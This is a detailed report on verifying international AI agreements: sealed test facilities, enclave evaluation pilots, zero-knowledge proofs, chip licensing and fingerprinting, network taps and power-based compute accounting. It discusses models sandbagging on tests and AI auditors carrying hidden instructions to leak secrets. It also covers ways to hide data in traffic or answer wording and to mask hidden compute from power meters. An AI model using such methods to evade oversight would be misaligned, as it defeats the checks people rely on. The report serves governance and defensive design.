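Harack and colleagues designed their proposals for difficult conditions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may also have to cover.

The neutral data centre works only if the secret keys built into its hardware stay secret and inspectors can establish that the building contains no hidden transmitter, which becomes harder as transmitters shrink. Harack and colleagues write that no publicly known solution is robust enough to solve such a facility's security problems, and that joint inspection would add to those problems. They know of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber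 capabilities. A building that held two rivals' best models would be an especially attractive target.

They think construction could plausibly start immediately. Converting an existing building might be quicker, but checking every part of it could use up some of the time saved. Devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work to develop and install. They expect the whole system to take a few years. Their summary of what states can verify lists rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

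The computers are probably a small part of the cost, most of which would go to guards, inspectors and secure engineering. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the weights of the trillion-parameter model, although running it would take more.

States could also put much larger computing facilities in neutral territory and train their models there. The models would then never have to leave the facility for testing, and a state that quit the agreement would risk losing its chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals might move computing power there gradually and in step. Training models there would require far more trust in the host than a small test facility does.

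Models that use the internet are hard to test in any sealed facility because the connection could carry secrets out or bring in outside help. Harack and colleagues think this problem may be impossible to resolve. The Verifier could test the model on stored copies of web pages, but an AI agent may behave differently there than on live websites.

### Fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors

A fixed test runs an agreed program on the secret model, such as one that asks 1,000 questions and counts the dangerous answers. Both sides can read the program beforehand to confirm that it sends out only the result, and the program can erase everything afterwards. But the test detects only what its designers thought to look for. The model could also sandbag, or deliberately do worse on the test than it could, which Harack and colleagues list among the open problems of model evaluation.

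Human auditors can follow up a strange answer and judge cases that no one foresaw. Governments already use them to inspect secret software. Microsoft and the Chinese company Huawei both let officials examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But auditors remember what they see, so Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for several years afterwards. For extreme cases, they consider having auditors live and work in isolation for years, though they think this would be unworkable in most situations.

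Human auditors also read too slowly to examine training data in full. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year. The small GPT-2 run in the experiments by Choi and colleagues used 8.8 billion tokens, or roughly 6.6 billion words, which would take that person 220 years to read. Auditors are more useful for examining short documents, such as the Prover's plan for using its chips, or the few items that a program has flagged.

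An AI auditor would combine some advantages of both. The Verifier could bring a language model into the trusted cluster to question the secret model or read its training data, and then report a verdict. The auditor could follow up suspicions as a human would, and the two sides could wipe the machine afterwards. Harack and colleagues envisage tests in which a specialised AI system reads text or watches video.

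The Prover could not tell from reading the auditor's weights whether they contained hidden instructions, such as to encode a secret in the verdict. Restricting the verdict to yes or no would limit how much could leak, but a bare "no" would not show the Prover what to correct or give other governments a basis for judging the finding. The Verifier, in turn, would worry that the Prover had planted text in its files to mislead the auditor.

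For this reason, human auditors make sense when an automated test gives an unclear result or one side disputes it, as Harack and colleagues suggest. The Prover would approve which files the auditor could see, and the auditor would still send out only a yes or no. Few people would then have to know the secrets, and automated tests would check most models without anyone reading them.

### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

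In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tried a small version of such a test with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data its owners do not want to share. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a public model, stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's secret questions.

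The test ran in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its data hidden from whoever operates the machine. The computer was part of Microsoft's cloud service and had an H100 and an AMD processor. Each organisation first published a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test program using the mock versions, and both organisations read and approved it. They also checked a signed statement from the hardware about the software it was running. The enclave then received the model and the questions through encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the researcher the results and shut down.

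The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. Rival governments would presumably take much longer to approve a program than partners on a call.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it without handing each other their files. It did not protect any real secrets, and the researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model. Harack has written that this approach "could be applied at scale today", which goes well beyond the evidence.

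### Google's test of a real commercial model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google had taken part in a test with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google sells commercially. AVERI, an American research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test, on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's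 responses.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve a problem that the earlier pilot avoided. Both sides are supposed to read all the code before it runs, but the code that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets. The paper proposes letting the model's owner black out the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator cannot see how the hidden code combines these functions, but knows that it cannot leak the questions through them.

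The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code could not be inspected or covered by the automatic check. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that it matched the version in use. Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what software was running.

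A rival state would have good reason to reject these terms. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In this test, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. If the United States were the Prover, an American cloud provider and chip manufacturer would be subject to its laws, so a Chinese Verifier could hardly assume that the two companies would refuse to cooperate with the US government.

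More information also left the enclave than a treaty might allow, because AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses themselves. This does Google little harm, since anyone can buy responses from the same model, but a state might refuse to share responses from an unreleased or military model.

The test used one H100, while frontier models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5 percent, but they took this figure from Nvidia and did not measure it. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Evaluators may get more practice with both before any treaty exists, because NIST, the US standards institute, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect the secrets of developers and data owners.

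### How a zero-knowledge proof of a computation works

A zero-knowledge proof could replace some of these tests without a shared building or trusted chips. The Prover would run the computation on its own machines and produce a short file that shows the result is correct and reveals nothing else. The neutron test for warheads applies a similar idea to physical objects. For a language model, the Prover might want to show that a model with a particular hash gives a particular answer to a question. In simplified form, it would do this as follows:

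1. The Prover publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers.
3. The Prover carries out the list and commits to the intermediate results.
4. It encodes these results as polynomials, which are sums of powers of a variable such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The encoding ensures that two polynomials are identical only if every step of the calculation is correct.
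5. The Verifier picks a random value of x, and the Prover shows that the two polynomials agree there.
6. Random numbers mixed in by the Prover keep the values it reveals from giving away anything about the weights.

One random check is enough because two different polynomials can agree at only relatively few points. If neither has a power of x higher than a million, they agree at no more than a million values of x. When the Verifier picks x at random from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ values, a Prover that made even one false step has less than one chance in two trillion of escaping detection.

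The Prover must do extra computation to provide this certainty. AI chips are fast because they work with short, rounded decimal numbers, but the proof needs exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The Prover also has to process the intermediate results again to build the proof. Parts of a language model that use other operations, such as exponentials, need additional steps.

### What the proofs cost

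*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports proving the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and the Verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds, however many steps the training had taken. An ordinary desktop computer can run such a step in well under a second, so proving the step took at least 900 times as long as running it.

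In the same year, *zkLLM*, by Sun, Li and Zhang, reported proofs of inference for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, running a 2,000-token text through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP. An AI chip does this in a fraction of a second, so producing a proof for a text of that length takes thousands of times longer than running the model.

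A 1,000-fold slowdown would make it impossible to prove a whole frontier training run. Ten thousand H100s can do 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days, but the proof would take them almost 320 years. Finishing it in 116 days would take ten million H100s, about half the number of frontier chips in Epoch AI's catalogue.

Proving only a random sample of the run's segments would take less computation. If the Prover divided the run into 10,000 segments and proved 60 of them, the proofs would still take six times as much computation as the run at a slowdown of 1,000, but only 6 percent as much at a slowdown of 10. Proofs of sampled segments could therefore become practical long before proofs of whole runs.

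Checking inference also takes far more computing with proofs than with re-execution. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, checking one response in a thousand would occupy about three chips with re-execution, but about 3,300 with proofs if producing a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the response itself.

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs were impractical at scale. They added that dramatic progress might quickly make proofs the most practical way to verify many AI rules, which would overturn much of their analysis. They were also unsure whether proofs would work for most of the questions an agreement would raise.

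Proofs of this kind reveal the Verifier's questions to the Prover, who has to run the model on them. These proofs suit rules that both sides can state openly, such as a limit on the number of training steps. A secret test for knowledge of biological weapons would still need a trusted cluster or some other way to hide the questions.

### What a correct proof cannot show

A correct proof shows that the Prover ran a particular computation, but it cannot show that the Prover ran nothing else. Harack and colleagues want a system that, unlike ordinary "verifiable computing", would also account for everything else the hardware did.

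Suppose a Prover trains one model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and proves every step. The proof would still be valid if the Prover then trained another model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips. A test in a trusted cluster has the same limitation, since it examines only the model the Prover brings. Finding the second model requires compute accounting, as it does with re-execution.

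## Security features inside AI chips

An AI chip handles all the code and data it computes with, so a record made on the chip could include work that the Prover leaves out of its declaration. Devices outside the chip detect only indirect signs of what it computed, such as power use. Baker and colleagues therefore think that security features built into the chips could give a clearer view than any of their other five layers. They also think this layer has the worst security problems, because the Prover owns the chips and may have made them.

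### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit published the first full design in 2023. It works as follows:

1. During training, the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, pauses the chip at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory to the Prover's storage.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy. This is the fingerprint, which it stores in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to.
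3. The Prover keeps a training record of every run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. For each fingerprint, it gives the Verifier hashes of the record that explains it.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
5. In a trusted cluster, the Verifier re-runs parts of the recorded training to confirm that it leads to those weights, and then checks whether the run complied with the rule.

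The firmware copies the weights at random times because the Prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each copy. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights. Each share contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs would practically never produce the same one. If a fingerprint matches none of the Prover's records, the Prover has hidden a run or falsified a record. The Prover needs records of its small runs too, because a fingerprint alone does not show how long a run lasted.

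The firmware could also store a hash of the data and settings before training starts, so the Prover commits to them without knowing which weights the chip will later fingerprint. Like the fixed data order, this makes a false record harder to create but does not work well for reinforcement learning.

The Prover could remove the storage drives from a server and send the rest to a neutral site, so inspectors would not have to enter the data centre.

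Shavit assumes that each chip stores a fingerprint about once every ten days. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, that means about 1,000 pauses a day. If each pause lasted one second and all the other chips had to wait, the run would lose about 17 minutes a day, or 1.2 percent of its time.

A harder problem is that the firmware has to identify which part of memory holds the weights, and this differs between programs. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models. Shavit saw no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish such work from AI training, and proposed exempting some chips from logging until researchers find one. The Verifier could then be confident only about the chips that the Prover let it monitor.

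### Secure boot, attestation and Confidential Computing

Secure boot is meant to stop the Prover from replacing the logging firmware, which would make the fingerprints worthless. Whoever approves the firmware, normally the chip's maker, signs it with a secret key. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and does not run the firmware if anyone has altered it. An old version without the logging feature would still have a valid signature, so the chip also needs rollback protection. It stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up.

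Attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what software a chip is running. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains how this works on the company's Blackwell chips. The factory fuses a secret signing key into each chip, where software cannot read it. The chip uses the key to sign a report on its state. An NVIDIA service compares this report and a similar one from the server's main processor with the values expected from unmodified software. If they match, customers can send the keys that decrypt their data or model.

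This exchange typically happens once, when the computer starts. That is enough for a customer who wants to know whether it is safe to send data, but a Verifier needs to know that the logging firmware was running all year. Baker and colleagues suggest using a firmware update to remove the option to turn secure boot off, having the chip count every clock cycle it runs without approved software, or having the Verifier request attestations at random times.

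Confidential Computing combines secure boot and attestation to run an agreed program on secret data, as in OpenMined's test enclaves for Anthropic and Google. A digital signature on the result confirms which program produced it. The two sides can also write restrictions into the program, such as allowing the Verifier's test to query a model but not read individual weights.

According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, its version of this protection does not cover faults in the program itself, attacks that stop the computer from working, or the security of networks and storage outside the protected area. The operator can also turn Confidential Computing on or off, so a signed result from the protected area is not evidence of what the chip did the rest of the time.

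### Certificates for everything a chip runs

Baker and colleagues propose using secure boot to make the chip issue a signed certificate for every job:

1. When the Prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and which parts of the memory will hold the weights and data.
2. The approved system software checks this declaration by examining the code and the data as the job runs.
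3. The software tests whether the job meets the rule, or saves what the Verifier needs to test it later in a trusted cluster.
4. The chip signs a certificate that links the result to the code, data and model that produced it.

A certificate for a trained model would identify its training code and data, while one for a piece of text would identify the model and input that produced it. A limited, open-source version already exists.

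Checking the Prover's declaration is still an unsolved problem. A Prover could declare a job as harmless and hide a model's weights in its output. The system software would have to recognise the weights by how the job uses them. For example, during training the chips regularly combine their results to update the weights, and the weights are the main output at the end. A Prover could also connect chips that lack the software to chips that have it. To prevent this, each chip could require a certificate from every chip it exchanges data with.

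The Prover might still delete an incriminating certificate. One defence is a counter on the chip that rises by one with each certificate and can never go down. If the counter stands at 4,812 and the Prover hands over 4,811 certificates, the Verifier knows that one is missing. The Verifier would send a new random number with each request for the count, and the chip would include that number in its signed reply, so that the Prover could not reuse an old reply.

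Another defence is to state on each certificate how much chip time the job took. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the certificates account for 5 million, the Prover has to explain the other 2.2 million. This works only if the Verifier knows how many chips there are and can tell whether the chips were idle during the missing hours.

### Licences that expire

Chips could also enforce the rule themselves. Baker and colleagues describe "compliance-locked" chips, which would slow down unless the Verifier regularly confirmed that their certificates were in order. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypted connections that limit how many chips can work together. Small groups of chips could then run anything, but nobody could assemble them into a large training cluster.

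Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out the simplest kind of lock, which turns a chip on or off whatever it is computing. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, with a licence number, the identity of one chip and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The chip handles licences as follows:

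1. After secure boot, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it asks for one and does no other work.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the number so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and starts work.
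5. It subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

The chip does not need an internet connection. Its owner can email the regulator a list of chips and load the files the regulator sends back.

Licensing can stop the chips in a hidden data centre from working even if the Verifier never finds the building. The chips need new licences to keep working, and to apply for them the Prover has to identify the chips and claim that they are somewhere legitimate. If inspectors go there and find the chips missing, the regulator can stop issuing licences for them.

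The protection depends on how long the licences last. Ten thousand H100s with 90 days of licences could perform up to 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they stopped, most of the way to a limit of 10²⁶. With 30 days of licences, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵. An owner could also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its existing licences before they issue more. The chip's memory may also set a minimum licence length. If a chip has 100 spare bits of permanent memory and uses one per licence, its licences must average at least 18 days for the memory to last five years.

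Licences also work only on chips that have the lock. A state could use older chips, or build a factory that makes chips without the lock. Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means.

### China's fear of a foreign off switch

If a foreign Verifier issues the licences, it can shut the chips down by withholding new licences, without secret access to the data centre. During a trade dispute or a war, it could stop a rival's commercial, medical and military AI as soon as the current licences ran out.

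Chinese officials have already objected to this possibility. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company was selling in China. In a statement quoted by China Daily (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It added that American AI experts had said the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) interprets the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act, a bill then before the US Congress. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

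The regulator cited statements by Americans, not a discovery in the chip. The episode is therefore good evidence of Chinese suspicion but no evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely. That suspicion caused trouble even for a chip that China was free to buy, and under an agreement, China would be asked to accept such a feature knowingly.

By December 2026, US congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would help officials locate chips but would not let them disable any. However, one of its sponsors, Congressman Bill Foster, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence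 before connecting.

An agreement could divide the power to issue licences among several regulators. Petrie suggests requiring all of them, or a fraction such as two thirds, to sign each licence. Suppose the United States, China and a neutral state each hold a key, and a licence needs two signatures. The United States could not shut down China's chips without the neutral state's help, and China could not license its own chips alone. Both would depend heavily on the neutral state.

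Baker and colleagues describe a weaker arrangement in which a few of the Prover's own chips would issue the licences and the Verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The Verifier could see which chips requested licences but could not refuse the requests. The Prover would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage. The arrangement would still help to reveal hidden clusters, and a state that fears an off switch might find it easier to accept.

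Neither arrangement removes the chip maker's power. As Petrie notes, anyone with the key that signs the firmware can make altered firmware look genuine. If an American company holds that key, China has to trust that company, no matter how many states sign the licences.

### What current chips can do

Nvidia's H100 has secure boot with rollback protection, according to the product document that Petrie quotes. Petrie concludes that the chip could probably support licences after a firmware update, and roughly estimates that a first version would take three months and a more robust one six. It was unclear how much protected memory the chip had left for recording used licences.

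Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, B200 and B300, all from its newer Blackwell generation, have Confidential Computing. The B200 and B300 can extend it across up to eight connected chips, but a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia reports that inference with the feature on runs at up to 98 percent of normal speed, and that jobs made up of many small tasks lose the most speed. Its measurements do not cover training. Baker and colleagues list Google, Graphcore and Huawei as other companies that have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. Huawei's version matters most for an agreement, because a Chinese Prover might not be using American chips.

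Nvidia already uses such features to keep track of chips. In November 2026 it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that confirms which chips a data centre has and where they are, but does not report what they compute. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. While Nvidia was developing the location check, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it relied on Confidential Computing and that customers would install the software themselves. Attestation therefore appears practical on a large scale when customers cooperate.

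The start-up Lucid Computing is trying to build software that would run in the protected area of an AI chip and report, with only a yes or no, whether the chip was running a particular model or training one, according to Free Times. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes the product more narrowly, as proof of where a model ran. The two articles also give different sizes for the company, 50 employees in one and 15 in the other. Neither describes a test against a chip owner who was trying to cheat. OpenMined's pilots are better documented, but they were not designed to account for what the chip did outside the test.

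### Whether a rival could trust the chip

Researchers with physical access to the hardware, some working alone on small budgets, have repeatedly defeated protections of this kind. A Prover has unlimited access to its own chips and far more money. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an American research institute's overview of verification methods, companies did not design current chip security to stop a well-resourced attacker.

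Shavit and Petrie both accept that a state could defeat the protections on one chip. Petrie argues that a Prover would have to do so reliably on thousands of chips, which might take expensive equipment and delicate work. Shavit argues that most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide, so inspectors who examine a random sample would probably find some of the damage. Tamper-evident packaging would make the damage easier to find. Both arguments are weaker against an attack that uses only software, because it is easy to repeat and leaves no physical trace.

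The chip industry could do more to find security weaknesses in its products. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to test their products by attacking them. Companies seldom pay more than $100,000 for a report of even a critical fault, and some pay nothing. The experts also recommended reserving a separate part of the chip for security, a feature that leading AI chips lack. Better security can make a chip slower or delay its release, so companies have a commercial reason to accept less of it. Companies can still improve their security. In the early to mid-2010s, people often broke through secure boot on iPhones, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

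A chip's security features are no use to a Verifier who distrusts its maker, even if nobody can break into the chip. Nvidia installs the signing keys in its chips and decides what counts as unmodified software, and a Chinese Verifier would have to trust Nvidia on both. An American Verifier would face the same problem with Huawei.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the maker disclose the design of the chip's security features. Inspectors could then take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the design. They might need to scan only the security features, which would be much faster than examining the whole chip. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use Caliptra, a security component whose design is public. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the component controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. The two sides would also have to cancel the maker's authority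 to approve firmware and create a new key for approving it.

The system software also needs checking. General-purpose operating systems have millions of lines of code, and researchers still find many faults in them. Baker and colleagues think a small program of tens of thousands of lines that isolates jobs from one another could be secure enough after extensive auditing.

### Faults that no update can fix

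A chip's maker can correct some faults by updating the firmware, but it cannot change the circuits after manufacture. It often cannot change the first program that runs at startup either, because that program is in permanent memory. Secure boot relies on both the circuits and this program. If someone finds a serious fault in either, every chip of that design keeps the fault, and the Verifier can no longer trust the firmware, certificates or licences that depend on the faulty circuits or program.

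The remedy might then be to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023 alone. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's catalogue would cost about $600 billion. Neither figure includes the computing time owners would lose while waiting for new chips.

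States could instead require better security only in new chips and wait for the old ones to become less important as faster models replace them. The Verifier would need other ways to monitor the older chips in the meantime. Petrie expected a more secure licensing system, built into the hardware, to take two to four years. Baker and colleagues think a large replacement programme might be feasible later, if states began with methods that are ready sooner. They add that existing features may prove secure enough.

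A fault in the checking hardware means replacing the whole $30,000 chip, because the same chip also does the AI work. If a separate device did the checking, only that device would need replacing.

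## Sensors and network monitors attached to AI chips

The Verifier can also monitor AI chips from outside, by copying the data that passes between them or measuring the electricity they use. Unlike an AI chip, a separate monitoring device performs only one function, so states can keep it simple, inspect it closely and buy its parts from suppliers the Verifier trusts. They can also attach it to chips already in use.

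Baker and colleagues expect sensors and network monitors to be easier to secure than AI chips, though still difficult. They mention that a graduate student used a laptop to break one of Intel's dedicated security components in 2020. The main drawback of monitoring from outside the chip is that it is less precise, so it suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

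### Where a network tap can sit

A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. A tap next to a chip could capture almost everything the chip exchanges with its memory and neighbouring chips. But these connections carry terabytes a second, Nvidia's connection between chips is proprietary, and manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the chip. To add a tap there, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

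Links between servers or racks are slower than those inside them, follow more open standards, and run through network cards and switches that technicians can replace. A monitor on these links misses traffic that stays inside a server or rack, which is most of the traffic in a modern cluster. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a model on 6,144 Nvidia chips, each chip could exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the other 71 chips in its rack, counting both directions, but only 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second with other racks.

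Even the slower links carry too much data to store in full. Baker and colleagues give a round figure of 100 gigabytes a second for links between servers, and a tap recording at that rate would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If ten thousand chips each sent 50 gigabytes a second to other racks, they would produce 43 million terabytes a day. A random sample of one millionth of that data would be 43 terabytes a day, which fits on a few large drives.

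Baker and colleagues sketch how a Verifier could use such samples:

1. Both sides install taps in tamper-evident cases and check that the chips have no other way to exchange large amounts of data.
2. The taps save random samples of the traffic, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip which calculations to do.
3. On computers that both sides have secured, the Verifier re-runs some of the kernels to confirm that their instructions do what the Prover says they do.
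4. It checks whether the kernels and the other sampled data could have come from the declared program, and only from that program.

Nobody knows how to do the last step, matching the recorded traffic to the declared program, reliably. The Prover declares a program that people can read, but other software translates it before it reaches the chips, and the taps record only fragments of the result. Declared and secret training both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so their fragments may look similar. The Verifier could translate the declared program and predict the traffic, or work backwards from the traffic to the program. Baker and colleagues list both approaches as open research problems.

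If the chips encrypt the data they send each other, as they may when using Confidential Computing, the samples can't be read without the keys. The Prover could release the keys to computers it supervises, or leave encryption off during normal operation and accept weaker security.

Taps that can also send data could test whether a chip's memory contains an undeclared model. The Verifier would fill most of the memory with random data and then ask for it back. If the chip returned everything correctly, it would have had little room for anything else. Sending 80 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of some chips, would take 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

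### Recording everything that leaves the building

The Verifier could instead monitor only the data centre's connections to the outside world, which carry far less traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving through these connections and sends the Verifier only the hashes. The Verifier can later pick some of the hashes and require the Prover to submit the original data to a trusted cluster for checking.

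The gateway also blocks ways the Prover could hide a message in network traffic. Some packet header fields can hold almost any number, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the Prover could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between packets.

This would make it hard to get a secret model out of the building, though it would not stop the Prover from training one there. The main remaining route would be to hide the model in the wording of ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips, all serving customers at full speed, could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues assumed a much smaller flow of text and estimated more than 200 days. Exactly repeatable inference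 would close most of this route.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

A device that shares a sealed case with the chip could observe much more than one at the edge of the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip or group of chips, with all its memory, in a tamper-proof enclosure with another chip called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would check what the AI chips do and sign statements about it. Processors in different enclosures could communicate securely to jointly certify a training run spread over thousands of chips.

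If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. This would keep a thief from using the chip but make false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand were triggered by mistake each year, a state with a million individually enclosed chips worth $30,000 each would lose $30 million a year.

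The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, like a compliance-locked chip. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to whole servers in tamper-proof enclosures.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers designs that build the monitoring into new chips, add hardware to existing ones, change only the firmware or software, or adapt the network card. The cheaper designs could arrive sooner but would detect less or be easier to defeat.

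In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described these devices as conceptual. Work on the enclosures has continued under the name TamperSec. A year after that paper, Cankaya and colleagues listed TamperSec's enclosures among "proposed solutions" and cited no test of one containing a guarantee processor.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting avoids the problem of reconstructing a program from its traffic, because it compares only totals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The method has three steps:

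1. Sensors outside the chips record power use and perhaps temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
2. The Verifier calculates how long the declared work should have taken and how much power it should have used. It relies on re-execution to confirm that the Prover really did this work.
3. It compares the two. Declared work that ran unusually slowly, or chips that used more power than it needed, could indicate hidden work.

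Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and the Prover uses 40 percent of this capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the Verifier's estimate can be off by 10 percent, the Prover could hide 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a secret run would take about eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

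A million chips would perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 90 days, and a 10 percent error could hide 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the limit. To keep hidden work below the limit, the Verifier would have to reduce the error to about 3 percent over 90 days, or 0.8 percent over a year. An accounting method that is accurate enough for today's small data centres could fail at the largest ones.

Metering 100 groups of 10,000 chips separately would help if the errors were random, because they would partly cancel out. A Prover that deliberately used the whole margin in every group could still hide just as much. But it would have to combine the work of 100 groups into a single training run, and a limit on traffic between the groups could make that difficult.

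### How much a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a Prover could hide from a perfect power meter. They start from the equation

energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead

The Verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations, but not the energy per operation, which depends on the number format, the numbers' values, where the chip stores them and the voltage. The Prover controls all four factors. The overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws, also varies.

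On an Nvidia A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the values. The chip can do 312 trillion such operations a second. Suppose the Prover declares work that uses 42 percent of this capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second:

- Honest work could use anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. If the Prover makes its declared work as cheap as possible, it has 143 watts to spare.
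- The overhead can vary by 41 watts, which brings the total to 184 watts.
- Hidden operations on 8-bit whole numbers can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts pays for about 361 trillion a second.

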